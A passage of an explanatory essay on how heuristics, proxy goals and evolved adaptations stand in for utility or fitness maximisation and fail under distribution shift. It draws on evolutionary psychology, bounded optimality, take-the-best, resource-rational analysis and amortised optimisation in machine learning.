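# Heuristics, proxies and adaptations as substitutes for maximising utility, and how they fail in new conditions

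## What heuristics, proxies and adaptations are

Heuristics, proxies and adaptations are what agents rely on instead of working out which action is best. An agent here is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a foraging bird, a chess program or a firm. Few agents calculate the full value of their options. They instead follow rules or pursue a quantity that usually goes along with what matters, and they mostly do well in familiar surroundings. Economists, psychologists, biologists and AI researchers have all studied these substitutes under different names, and all have found that a substitute that works under particular conditions can stop working when those conditions change.

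### Utility, expected utility and fitness

Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome: someone who would rather have tea than coffee gives tea the higher utility. Since people seldom know for certain what an act will lead to, decision theorists work with expected utility, which Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. The weights are the probabilities that the act leads to each outcome:

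EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

A visit to the doctor may catch a disease early or may waste the fee. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that early detection has a utility of 100, a wasted fee has a utility of −2, and the chance of early detection is 5%. The visit then has an expected utility of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−2) = 3.1. If staying at home has a utility of zero, the patient should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats expected utility theory as a theory of how people should decide, but classical economists often made the much stronger claim that it describes how people actually decide.

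Fitness plays a similar role in biology. It measures how well an inherited design spreads copies of itself into later generations, either by helping its bearer reproduce or by helping the bearer's relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same design. Biologists call this combined measure inclusive fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, define fitness as the expected result of a design rather than the number of children one individual has. Suppose one design gives its bearers 2.2 surviving offspring on average and a rival gives 2.0. The first is fitter, even if lightning kills one of its bearers before it breeds.

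An underlying value is the quantity that a rule or proxy is supposed to serve, such as utility, fitness or a designer's intended goal.

### A rule, a quantity and a trait

A heuristic is a simple rule that picks an action from a few cues without computing the utility of the options. A traveller who walks into the fullest restaurant without comparing menus is using one, with the crowd as her only cue. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as strategies that ignore some of the information, and say that people may use them unconsciously. They argue that a heuristic need not err more often than a full calculation, contrary to an older view, and that only evidence can show how well a given rule does in an uncertain world. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and argue that a mind can cope with uncertainty better by ignoring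 some of the information than by trying to use it all.

A proxy is something that an agent or an observer measures or pursues in place of the underlying value, because the two usually go together. A restaurant's star rating is a proxy for the quality of its food. A proxy that the agent itself pursues is a proxy goal, and it need not be simple. A chef who designs every menu around the inspectors' tastes may plan harder than any other chef, but her goal is to win stars rather than to serve good food.

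An adaptation is an inherited trait or rule that natural selection kept because it raised fitness in past environments. Winning the lottery, burning coal and irrigating fields may all help someone raise more children, but Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, don't count them as adaptations because none of them results from a history of selection on a recurring design. They also exclude by-products, such as the whiteness of bone. Bone contains calcium because calcium made it hard, and it is white only because calcium salts happen to be white.

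Some adaptations are heuristics. In one species of cleaner fish, an individual typically starts life as a female and turns male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. The adaptation is this conditional rule, together with the organs that carry it out, rather than either sex itself.

The human taste for sugar illustrates all these terms. It is an adaptation, since ancestors who sought out scarce calories were more likely to survive and have children. Sweetness is a proxy for calories, which were themselves a proxy for reproduction. "Eat sweet things when you find them" is a heuristic with a single cue. A person who plans a detour past the bakery to get something sweet is pursuing a proxy goal.

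### The outer process and the agent

The sugar example involves both an outer process and an agent, which are easily confused. The outer process, such as evolution, a training algorithm or a designer, selects or shapes the agent's rules. The resulting agent then acts. Selection favoured ancestors who got enough calories, but the tongue responds to sweetness and the eater wants cake. The eater need not think about reproductive fitness or have any internal record of it.

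*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with nested levels of this kind. The outer level learns slowly and needs a great many trials, but it learns from real outcomes such as death, bankruptcy and reproduction. The inner level learns quickly from few trials but may be misguided. For example, a firm's managers can pursue the wrong target for years before bankruptcy stops them.

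An organism's genes are set at conception, so nothing it encounters afterward had any part in designing it. Tooby and Cosmides think people lose sight of this because selection superficially resembles goal-seeking, which makes it easy to suppose that evolution has a goal and that the organism must share it. In their 1992 chapter they write, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular predicament. Over many generations it built the mechanisms that now produce that behaviour, often usefully and sometimes not.

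Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers asks how the salt increases Susan's fitness. An adaptationist asks what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how that mechanism suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene. The second question has an answer even if the salt does Susan no good. Where such mechanisms involve goals, Tooby and Cosmides expect those goals to be immediate ones, like staying warm or protecting an infant. They think a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that human beings do not work that way, and they offer little support for the stronger one beyond references.

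Robin Dunbar and Austin Hughes defended the opposing view. Dunbar suggested in 1988 that varied social behaviour within a species expresses one underlying rule, something like maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. Hughes argued in 1987 that biologists who explain a widespread behaviour must appeal to what it contributes to fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides, who quote both at the start of their paper, accept the idea of organisms striving for fitness as an aid to building models, as long as nobody takes it for a fact.

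The principle reached people who work on AI largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), although the essay is not about AI. A Phillips-head screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, even though its designer meant it to turn screws, because that purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, therefore distinguishes a thing's cause, its shape, its consequences and its meaning to a user. The cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes the eater want more food like the last mouthful. Its consequences today include a plan to buy chocolate, weight gain and, on his account, fewer dates and fewer children.

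He gives no figures for that last link. He also exaggerates when he says that nobody bent on spreading their genes would eat a cookie unless starving, since one cookie would hardly affect how many descendants a well-fed person has. The case still works as an illustration, because the liking for sweetness did not fade when calories became cheap.

Writers on AI later picked up the idea. The post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) links to the essay, and its title applies the same idea to the reward signal used in training. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, has a reference entry on the principle.

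### The chess computer

The best objection to the essay came from a commenter called Tim, who compared the slogan to saying that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, executes instructions and so does not maximise the value of its position. Deep Blue does both, because it maximises by executing instructions. On this view, the essay confuses how organisms behave, which is by executing adaptations, with why they behave that way, which is to maximise expected fitness. Organisms fail in strange surroundings because their expectations no longer match reality, but this does not show that they aren't maximising, just as losing a game does not show that Deep Blue isn't.

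He is right that the two descriptions are compatible, since any maximiser made of physical parts also executes something. So we can't infer from the word "executes" whether an agent maximises, let alone what it maximises.

Another commenter answered that Deep Blue represents the value of its position and chooses moves by that value, while a typical animal doesn't represent fitness or choose its actions by it. Tim replied that the name fits if organisms act roughly as an expected-fitness maximiser would, given the same inputs. Critics then pointed to people who deliberately have no children. If "maximising expected fitness" describes them too, it describes any behaviour and predicts nothing. Tim also dismissed the fitness-maximising organism as a straw man that nobody had ever believed in, which is hard to reconcile with Dunbar and Hughes.

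He did concede, though, that every such maximiser has some internal representation of its expected fitness and maximises that. This nearly ends the dispute, because an internal stand-in that the agent maximises is a proxy goal. The remaining question is what the stand-in tracks, and the way to answer it is to change the conditions and see what the behaviour follows.

Behaviour in ordinary conditions cannot show whether an agent maximises an underlying value, V, or a proxy for it, P, if the action with the highest P has also had the highest V in every situation so far. Both kinds of agent would have behaved identically, and watching them for longer in the same situations will not help. To tell them apart, an observer needs a distinguishing case, in which pursuing P yields much less V than the best available action would.

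Deep Blue can search ahead for a strong move in a legal chess position that no one has ever played. It chooses moves by the score that its program computes, and in that sense it is a maximiser. But if the organisers changed the rules so that the first player to lose all his pieces won the match, Deep Blue would go on guarding its pieces unless someone changed its code. Its engineers wanted it to win, but it maximises a score that stood for winning under the old rules.

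*Adaptation Executors*, the Alignment Forum entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor, gives the prediction for taste buds. If taste followed fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. If taste follows sweetness and fat, they will still like cheeseburgers. Everyday experience supports the second explanation, though measuring the strength of the effect takes diet trials.

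An agent that pursued fitness but held false beliefs would also go wrong in new conditions, and Tim relied on this possibility. A fair test therefore has to make sure the agent knows the facts. Someone who eats cake because they believe it is scarce, life-saving food may be a mistaken maximiser, but someone who knows exactly what the third slice will do and still wants it is pursuing something other than fitness. Contraception is also a weaker example than it looks. As Tim noted, parents with a small family can put more into each child, so fewer births need not mean fewer descendants in the end.

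### Distribution shift

Machine learning researchers call a change in conditions distribution shift. The distribution is the range of situations an agent meets, together with how often each one occurs. It shifts if, between the time a rule formed and the time it is used, there is a change either in which situations occur or in how cues relate to outcomes. Chocolate is an example of the first kind of shift, since no hunter-gatherer ever encountered it. Honey is an example of the second, because it tastes as it always did, but for a well-fed person its sweetness no longer indicates a food worth a long search. A situation is out-of-distribution if it was absent or very rare while the rule was forming.

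Evolutionary psychologists have a close counterpart, the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Tooby and Cosmides use the term for a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions that bore on a given adaptation, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected fitness. It does not refer to a particular place or period, such as life on the savannah. Whether conditions count as new therefore depends on the rule in question. A supermarket is a new environment for human appetite but not for human vision, because light behaves there as it always has.

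Recent conditions have little weight in that composite. They estimate that the last 50,000 human generations matter a hundred times more than the last 500. Their calculation weights every generation equally, but a trait that depends on a single gene can spread faster than that suggests. They make an exception for the ability of herding peoples to digest milk after weaning.

A rule can fail when a single condition changes. People appear to lose sexual interest in those they lived closely with in their first years. For most of human history those companions were usually kin, so the rule prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and as adults they had little sexual interest in one another. They presumably knew who their parents were, so a false belief about kinship is a poor explanation. The avoidance followed shared infancy, which had once indicated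 kinship, rather than kinship itself. This evidence is observational, and other features of kibbutz life may have contributed. But a researcher convinced that people maximise fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage in avoiding childhood companions, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive, and Tooby and Cosmides complain that anyone can invent such stories endlessly.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that selection should long ago have produced creatures that actively maximise their fitness, since they would by definition be fitter than creatures that merely execute adaptations. This assumes that a maximiser can find the best action in time and that the search uses none of its resources.

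## Why calculating utility costs more than following a rule

A maximiser has to compare its options before it acts, and the number of action sequences to compare grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. An agent that has *b* options at each step and plans *d* steps ahead has b^d sequences to compare. For example, ten options and ten steps give ten billion sequences, which a machine that evaluated a billion per second would finish in ten seconds. With twenty steps there are 10^20 sequences, and the same machine would need more than 3,000 years.

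Chance adds more branches. If each action has two possible outcomes, every step multiplies the number of branches by twenty instead of ten, and the ten-second job takes almost three hours.

Programmers can often avoid much of this work, because a good search method discards whole groups of sequences without examining each one. But nobody has found a shortcut that works for every problem. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), which dates from 1987, discusses the difficulty for medical software. Such software may represent diseases and symptoms as a network, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. Where several paths connect the same facts, exact calculation is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method solves every such problem in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Horvitz separates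 the value of a better answer from the harm done by waiting for it. He argues that when delay is harmful, a rule of thumb can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even if the rule's accuracy is uncertain.

A fielder running to catch a high ball follows a rule rather than calculating where the ball will land. The calculation would require the ball's distance, speed, angle and spin, along with the wind and air resistance. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, players instead fix their gaze on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, which takes them to the right spot. This rule works only once the ball is high in the air. Earlier in its flight, the player has to run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate.

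An agent could also avoid calculating by storing a list of the right answers, but a list takes up memory. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a very large lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using rules that fit in a short booklet. Because people have limited memory and many other things to remember, making about 30 extra moves is better for them than memorising the table.

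### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began to build a theory of choice for agents with limited time and limited powers of deliberation. He called their kind of rationality bounded rationality. He proposed that they satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who must pick one of seven gambles and hopes to win at least $5. If all the payoffs of the second gamble lie between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking at the other five.

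Satisficing describes many real decisions well, but it does not tell a designer when to satisfice. Economists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they assumed that satisficing was the method to use. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that also covered the choice of method. They compared four notions of rationality, and chess illustrates the differences.

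A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has perceived. Working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

Calculative rationality is a weaker standard, which an agent meets if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program of this kind will find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say it may take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament, it would run out of time and lose before finding the move.

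Deciding what is worth thinking about also takes time, and choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, much as a chess player decides which lines to examine before examining them. Chess programs limit how far they look ahead by using rough rules that nobody has shown to be optimal.

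Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment, with the cost of computing counted:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and l is one of those programs. E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with its probability, and V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l in them. "Argmax" picks the program with the highest V. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time because the world changes while a program computes, so a slow program gets worse results.

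A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which. Some program always meets their standard, but the standard gives no general method for finding it. The best program doesn't have to calculate utilities, either. The utility function defines the designer's problem, and a program may score well on it without representing it, just as an adaptation can raise fitness in an animal that has no idea of fitness.

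"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) finds the best program for simple machines. One is a mail sorter that must read the address on each envelope and send it to a bin before the next one arrives. The sorter has several reading procedures, each with a known running time t and average quality q. If the next envelope comes at a fixed moment, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the procedure with the highest q − ct.

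When the deadline is unpredictable, running quicker, less accurate procedures first can work better than running only the most accurate one. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A machine that runs them in that order, and acts on the best result it has when the deadline comes, gets an expected quality of 0.25. By the same calculation, the seven-second procedure alone would get 0.21, because it would finish before the deadline only 30% of the time.

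### The resource-rational formula

Lieder and Griffiths apply this reasoning to the human mind. The heuristic that a person should use, on their account, is the one with the highest expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of computing it:

h* = argmax { 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | s₀, h, E, B] }, for h in H(B)

B is the person's brain, H(B) is the set of heuristics it can carry out, and h is one of them. 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability, and the upright bar means "given". So the first term is the average utility u of the results that h produces in environment E when the person starts from situation s₀, which includes what she observes and what she already believes. In the second term, t_h is the time h takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it ties up, such as attention and working memory, and λ is the value per unit of time of using a unit of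 those resources on something else. A driver in heavy traffic has a higher λ than a passenger on a train.

The ordinary expected-utility formula ranks acts. This one ranks ways of choosing an act, and charges each of them for the effort.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can either search all its options or follow a rule. The search finds an option worth 10 units of utility but uses up 2 units. The rule finds an option worth 9.4 on average and uses up only 0.1. Then conditions change, and the option the rule picks is worth only 7, while a search would still find one worth 10.

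| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 10 − 2 = 8.0 | 10 − 2 = 8.0 |
| Rule | 9.4 − 0.1 = 9.3 | 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 |

The rule earns 1.3 more than searching in familiar conditions and 1.1 less in new ones. If the agent cannot tell the two apart, it has to use one policy for both. If a share p of cases are new, the rule earns 9.3 − 2.4p on average, which equals the 8.0 from searching when p = 1.3 / 2.4, or about 54%. Below that share, the agent does better on average by keeping the rule, even though searching would earn more in every new case. Someone who saw only the new cases would wrongly conclude that the agent had a bad policy.

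The 54% break-even share depends heavily on the other numbers. If searching reduced utility by 1 instead of 2, the share would fall to 12.5%. If the rule's choice in new conditions were worth −20, it would fall to about 4%, so following a rule can be worse than searching even when new conditions are rare. The example also assumes that searching works equally well in new conditions, which would not be true of an agent that relied on outdated beliefs. An agent that could recognise the new cases with little effort would do better to search in those and follow the rule in the rest.

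Agents can also plan less by pursuing a subgoal nearer than their final goal. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the resource-rational formula to study this in a simulated farm, where the manager has 20 steps to bring five quantities close to their targets. One quantity, Crowding, grows exponentially if the manager neglects it. The simulated managers, which looked only one step ahead, scored 0.069 on average when they pursued the final goal directly, and 0.696 when the researchers had them first bring Crowding to zero and one other quantity close to 4. Singhi and colleagues report that the subgoal also helped human participants.

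This subgoal is a proxy goal because reaching it earns no points by itself. A manager who could see all 20 steps would not need it. Griffiths makes the same point about subgoals in general, that an agent with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end without them.

### Why a simple rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that when data are limited, ignoring some information and following a simple rule can give a better answer than more calculation, even if gathering information and computing take no effort. The argument so far was only that more calculation takes too much effort, even though it gives a better answer.

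Their main example is a heuristic called take-the-best, which judges which of two objects has more of something, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues with yes-or-no answers and works as follows:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that is positive for one object and negative for the other.
3. Infer that the object with the positive cue has more.

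The validity of a cue is the proportion of the inferences it makes possible that are correct. In a made-up example, exactly one city in each of 50 pairs has a first-division football team, and that city is the larger in 40 of them, so the cue has a validity of 0.8. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* gives the example of someone judging whether Milan or Modena is larger. She remembers that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not, and since this is her most valid cue, she picks Milan without considering anything else.

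Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with two other methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. The others were multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each object and weights them equally. Each method was fitted to one half of the data and tested on the other. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two, and predicted more accurately than either. Regression fitted the first half better than tallying did, but its predictions for the second half were worse. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the outcome, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

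The explanation comes from statistics, where the error of a prediction has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we fit a method separately to many samples of the same size. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the method's predictions. Variance is how much those predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the randomness that no method could predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits chance features of its sample that will not recur.

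Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days better than simpler or more complex curves did. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted temperatures there better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true curve's shape.

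Take-the-best succeeds because it ignores how much cues overlap. Cues often do overlap, since a capital city, for example, is also likely to have a large airport. Complex methods try to estimate the overlap, but they do it badly when there are few data. When researchers altered take-the-best to account for overlap, its accuracy on the city problem fell to about that of the complex methods. Surprisingly, the altered version did better than the original in an artificial environment where the cues did not overlap at all. Ignoring overlap therefore improves accuracy in many natural environments, but Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that it sometimes reduces it.

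Investors face the same difficulty. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally among his investments. Researchers later compared an equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems, giving the methods ten years of stock data to estimate their parameters from. None of the methods consistently earned more than the equal split, which needed no data.

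Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules often beat regression but deny that this is because they ignore information. They use Bayesian models, in which a learner starts with a prior (its initial assumptions about how probable each answer is) and revises it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the less a given amount of data changes it.

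Parpart and colleagues start from a prior that treats each cue's direction as known and its weight as probably small. As they strengthen this prior, the estimated weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Only the ratios affect a comparison between two objects, so with an infinitely strong prior the learner just counts the cues favouring each object, which is tallying. With an infinitely weak prior, it behaves much like ordinary regression. A second model has a prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues, and take-the-best is a limiting case of that model.

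They then tested the models in between on the same 20 data sets. On every data set and at every training sample size, a model with a medium-strength prior predicted better than tallying. On this evidence, an agent should give doubtful information less weight but never discard it. They also found that take-the-best can lose its lead as data accumulate. In predicting house prices, it beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite work on city populations in which take-the-best stayed ahead of its rivals at every sample size, so its lead depends on both the problem and the amount of data.

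Parpart and colleagues better explain why these rules succeed. Tallying and take-the-best contain assumptions about the world that happen to be roughly right. But they leave out the effort of computing, and on their account a Bayesian is guaranteed to succeed only if its prior suits the environment. They found the best strength of prior by comparing accuracy on test cases. An animal or a person would have to learn or inherit it, and might reasonably settle for counting cues.

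Their result also matters when conditions change, because no amount of data can shift an infinitely strong prior. An agent that tallies with fixed cue directions will keep counting a cue in favour of an option long after the cue has begun to point the other way, unless something outside the rule corrects the agent.

### An animal that goes by its energy reserves

A simple rule can perform nearly as well as a Bayesian learner, even one with the right prior. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) simulated an animal trying to survive 2,000 time steps of about an hour each, roughly a winter for a small bird. Each hour, the animal decides how hard to forage. At full intensity, it has a 70% chance of finding food when food is plentiful and a 30% chance when food is scarce. Conditions have a 1% chance of switching each hour, so good and bad spells last 100 hours on average.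 The animal burns one unit of energy an hour, gains five or six when it finds food, and can store up to 100. It starves if it runs out, but foraging exposes it to predators, and a fat animal escapes them less easily.

Higginson and colleagues worked out the best foraging policy for animals with different kinds of information. One animal always knows whether food is plentiful. A Bayesian learner estimates this from its own record of finds and failures. A third animal keeps no record and responds only to its current energy reserves. Reserves tend to rise in good spells and fall in bad ones, so they serve as a crude memory of recent conditions. Two other animals, included for comparison, don't track the food supply. One, the pessimist, always behaves as if food were scarce. The other assumes a fixed probability that food is plentiful, set at the value that keeps it alive longest.

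At the default settings, the animal guided by its reserves survived almost as often as the Bayesian learner, with a difference of 0.04%. The difference was below 1% at most other settings. Even perfect knowledge of current conditions usually improved survival by much less than 5%.

The Bayesian learner had a clear advantage when good and bad spells differed greatly and lasted only about 20 hours, because reserves change too slowly to keep up with such swings. Nobody knows the cost of Bayesian learning to an animal, so Higginson and colleagues assumed it was twice that of responding to reserves. On that assumption, learning is also worthwhile when the differences are slight and the changes rare. If the food supply is nearly always good or nearly always bad, or changes very fast, an animal that assumes a fixed probability does better than one that learns or one that responds to its reserves.

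They also placed the animals in worlds where spells were longer or shorter than those their policies were designed for. Perfect knowledge of the present then often did worse than both learning and reserves. An animal with perfect knowledge can see that food is plentiful today, but it acts on a mistaken expectation of how long that will last, whereas learned estimates and fat reserves both respond to what has happened recently. Of these two, Bayesian learning did better when conditions changed faster than expected, and reserves did better when they changed more slowly. When spells were far longer than expected, even the pessimist did better than the animal with perfect knowledge.

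This simulation doesn't show that any real animal bases its foraging on its reserves. Higginson and colleagues suggest testing this by altering the hormones that signal hunger without altering the animal's experience of finding food, then seeing whether its foraging follows the hormones or the experience. The simulated rule was also the best response to reserves that a computer could find. A real animal would need such a response built in, and some process would have to find it first.

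### The cost of choosing a rule

Choosing the best heuristic is itself a calculation, and perhaps a harder one than the decision the heuristic was meant to simplify. An agent that tried to reduce this calculation would need a method for choosing heuristics, then a method for choosing that method, and so on without end. Metalevel rationality has this problem at the first step, because an agent that must find the best way to think about each decision before making it has gained nothing.

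Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer choose a program once, for all the situations it will meet. The program then runs without checking whether it is the best one. Lieder and Griffiths give the same answer for people. They say that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the problem in their formula for most of our decisions, and that a person never has to solve it herself.

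Whether a rule is worth finding depends on how often it will be used. Suppose that finding the rule in the earlier example meant losing 13,000 units through trial and error. That loss wouldn't be worthwhile for a single decision, since the rule gains only 1.3 units over searching. But a lineage that uses the rule 10,000 times in familiar conditions recovers the loss, and every later use adds a net gain. In evolution, the loss fell on the ancestors who went hungry or died with worse rules. Selection also ends the regress, because nobody has to decide which rules to try. Rules vary, and some of their bearers leave more offspring than others.

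The reply explains how agents can come to have good rules with little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are the best ones. Lieder and Griffiths concede that the outer processes also have limits, and that having a separate heuristic for every situation would be prohibitively demanding, partly because the agent would have to select among them. It may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, which brings back a small part of the regress. They think it is too early to say how close people come to the ideal, and some of the evidence they review suggests that people fall short. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, participants gather more information before deciding than they would under the policy that earns the most points per second.

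Lieder and Griffiths therefore offer a second formula, in which the best heuristic is the one with the highest expected net value given the information that experience and evolution have so far supplied about the environment. The first formula refers to the environment as it really is. A rule can be the right choice by the second formula and a bad one by the first, and this happens most easily when the environment has changed since experience and evolution supplied that information.

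## How learning stores answers instead of working them out again

A taxi driver who is new to a city plans each trip on a map. After twenty years he turns at the right corners without planning, because he has learned a rule that maps situations to actions or values and now only looks it up. Machine learning researchers call such rules amortised, since the agent spreads the effort of learning them over many later uses. The rule saves the driver effort on each trip, but it can fail when the city closes a bridge.

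### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, brought this distinction from statistics into debates about AI. A direct optimiser works out an answer afresh each time it meets a situation. An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of examples, each pairing a situation with a good answer, and afterwards applies what it learned. In symbols:

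direct: answer(x) = argmin L(x, y), for y in A

amortised: φ* = argmin 𝔼[ℓ(y, f_φ(x))], for (x, y) drawn from D; then answer(x) = f_φ*(x)

Here x is the situation, y is an answer and A is the set of available answers. L measures how bad an answer is in that situation, and "argmin" picks the answer with the lowest L. In the second line, f_φ is a function, such as a neural network, whose output depends on adjustable numbers φ. D is the collection of examples, and ℓ measures how far the function's answer is from the one in the example. These equations are simpler than Millidge's, which concern a problem in statistics, and follow a version that a commenter on the post suggested.

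The direct optimiser does its minimising when it makes a decision, while the amortised one does it during training and then only evaluates f when a decision is needed. The amortised optimiser's loss compares its answers with examples rather than with consequences, so if the examples have gone out of date, the network will accurately reproduce outdated answers.

According to Millidge, searching and learning from examples also differ in what they gain from extra computing power. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, whereas one that learns from examples would have to see millions of games. More computing lets the first find moves unlike any it has made before, but it only brings the second closer to the best summary of its examples. Suppose someone asks a language model, a program trained to predict text, for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem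 nobody has solved yet. The training data contain no such book, so a better model would give a better imitation of what people today would guess it says.

Several readers disputed the division. One pointed out that computing power can also go into producing examples. If a learner explores widely enough, its data will include the same extreme solutions a search would find, and it will learn to repeat them. Another objected that we can describe any task as modelling a distribution of answers, so the label "amortised" does not make a system safer.

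They also disagreed about whether a learned mapping could contain a search. Millidge agreed that it could, since the best way to produce the right answer to some problems is to solve them. But he thought this would be difficult in the networks of the time, which passed each input through a fixed number of layers and never looped back. One commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a search requires, and that language models imitate people pursuing goals well enough to suggest they already do something like it. Another answered that a large stock of heuristics could produce the same behaviour without any search. A third noted that a language model loops in one sense, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. A model that writes out its steps can carry out part of a search in its own text.

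Developers can often use either method to pursue the same goal. For example, if they have a program that scores a chatbot's replies, they can have the chatbot write a hundred replies to each question and send the one with the highest score. This requires no further training but takes a lot of computing per question. Alternatively, they can use the scores to train the chatbot until its first reply usually scores well.

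### A learned policy that narrows a search

Most strong planning programs combine stored answers with search. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searches ahead using trained networks. One, the policy, gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. Another estimates from the position alone who is likely to win. The search spends most of its time on moves that the policy rates highly, and it can stop a line of play early and use the estimate instead of playing to the end.

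A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 3.9 billion ways to play the next four. If a stored policy narrowed each choice to, say, five moves, only 625 sequences would remain. AlphaGo can still search the moves its policy rates as unlikely, but if the policy gives a strong move a probability near zero, the search may run out of time before trying it.

Searching can also improve the stored rule. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained its policy on the results of its searches, so the policy learned to quickly suggest moves that had previously taken a search to find.

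### Reward and the Q-learning update

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. A model-based agent plans using a model of what each action leads to. A model-free agent works without a model and stores either a policy or the value of each action. Millidge treats model-based methods as direct and model-free methods as amortised.

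Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a model-free method. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. This is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes the action and chooses well afterwards. After every action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the situation it is now in. "Max" takes the highest stored value among the actions a′ available there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α is the share of that gap that the agent corrects in each update.

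The agent then picks the action with the highest stored value, except when it occasionally experiments. In that sense it is a maximiser, like Deep Blue, but it maximises stored values. The reward affects its choices only by changing those values. If someone switched off the updating and then removed the reward, the agent would behave as before.

### The lever that starts to do harm

Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for food. In this example, with invented numbers, eating the food gives a reward of 1, pressing the lever has a stored value of 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Someone then makes the food harmful, so eating it gives a reward of −1.

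A planner that has learned the food is now worth −1 stops pressing the lever at once, without having to try it again, because its model predicts that pressing leads to the food. A planner that had not learned of the change would keep pressing.

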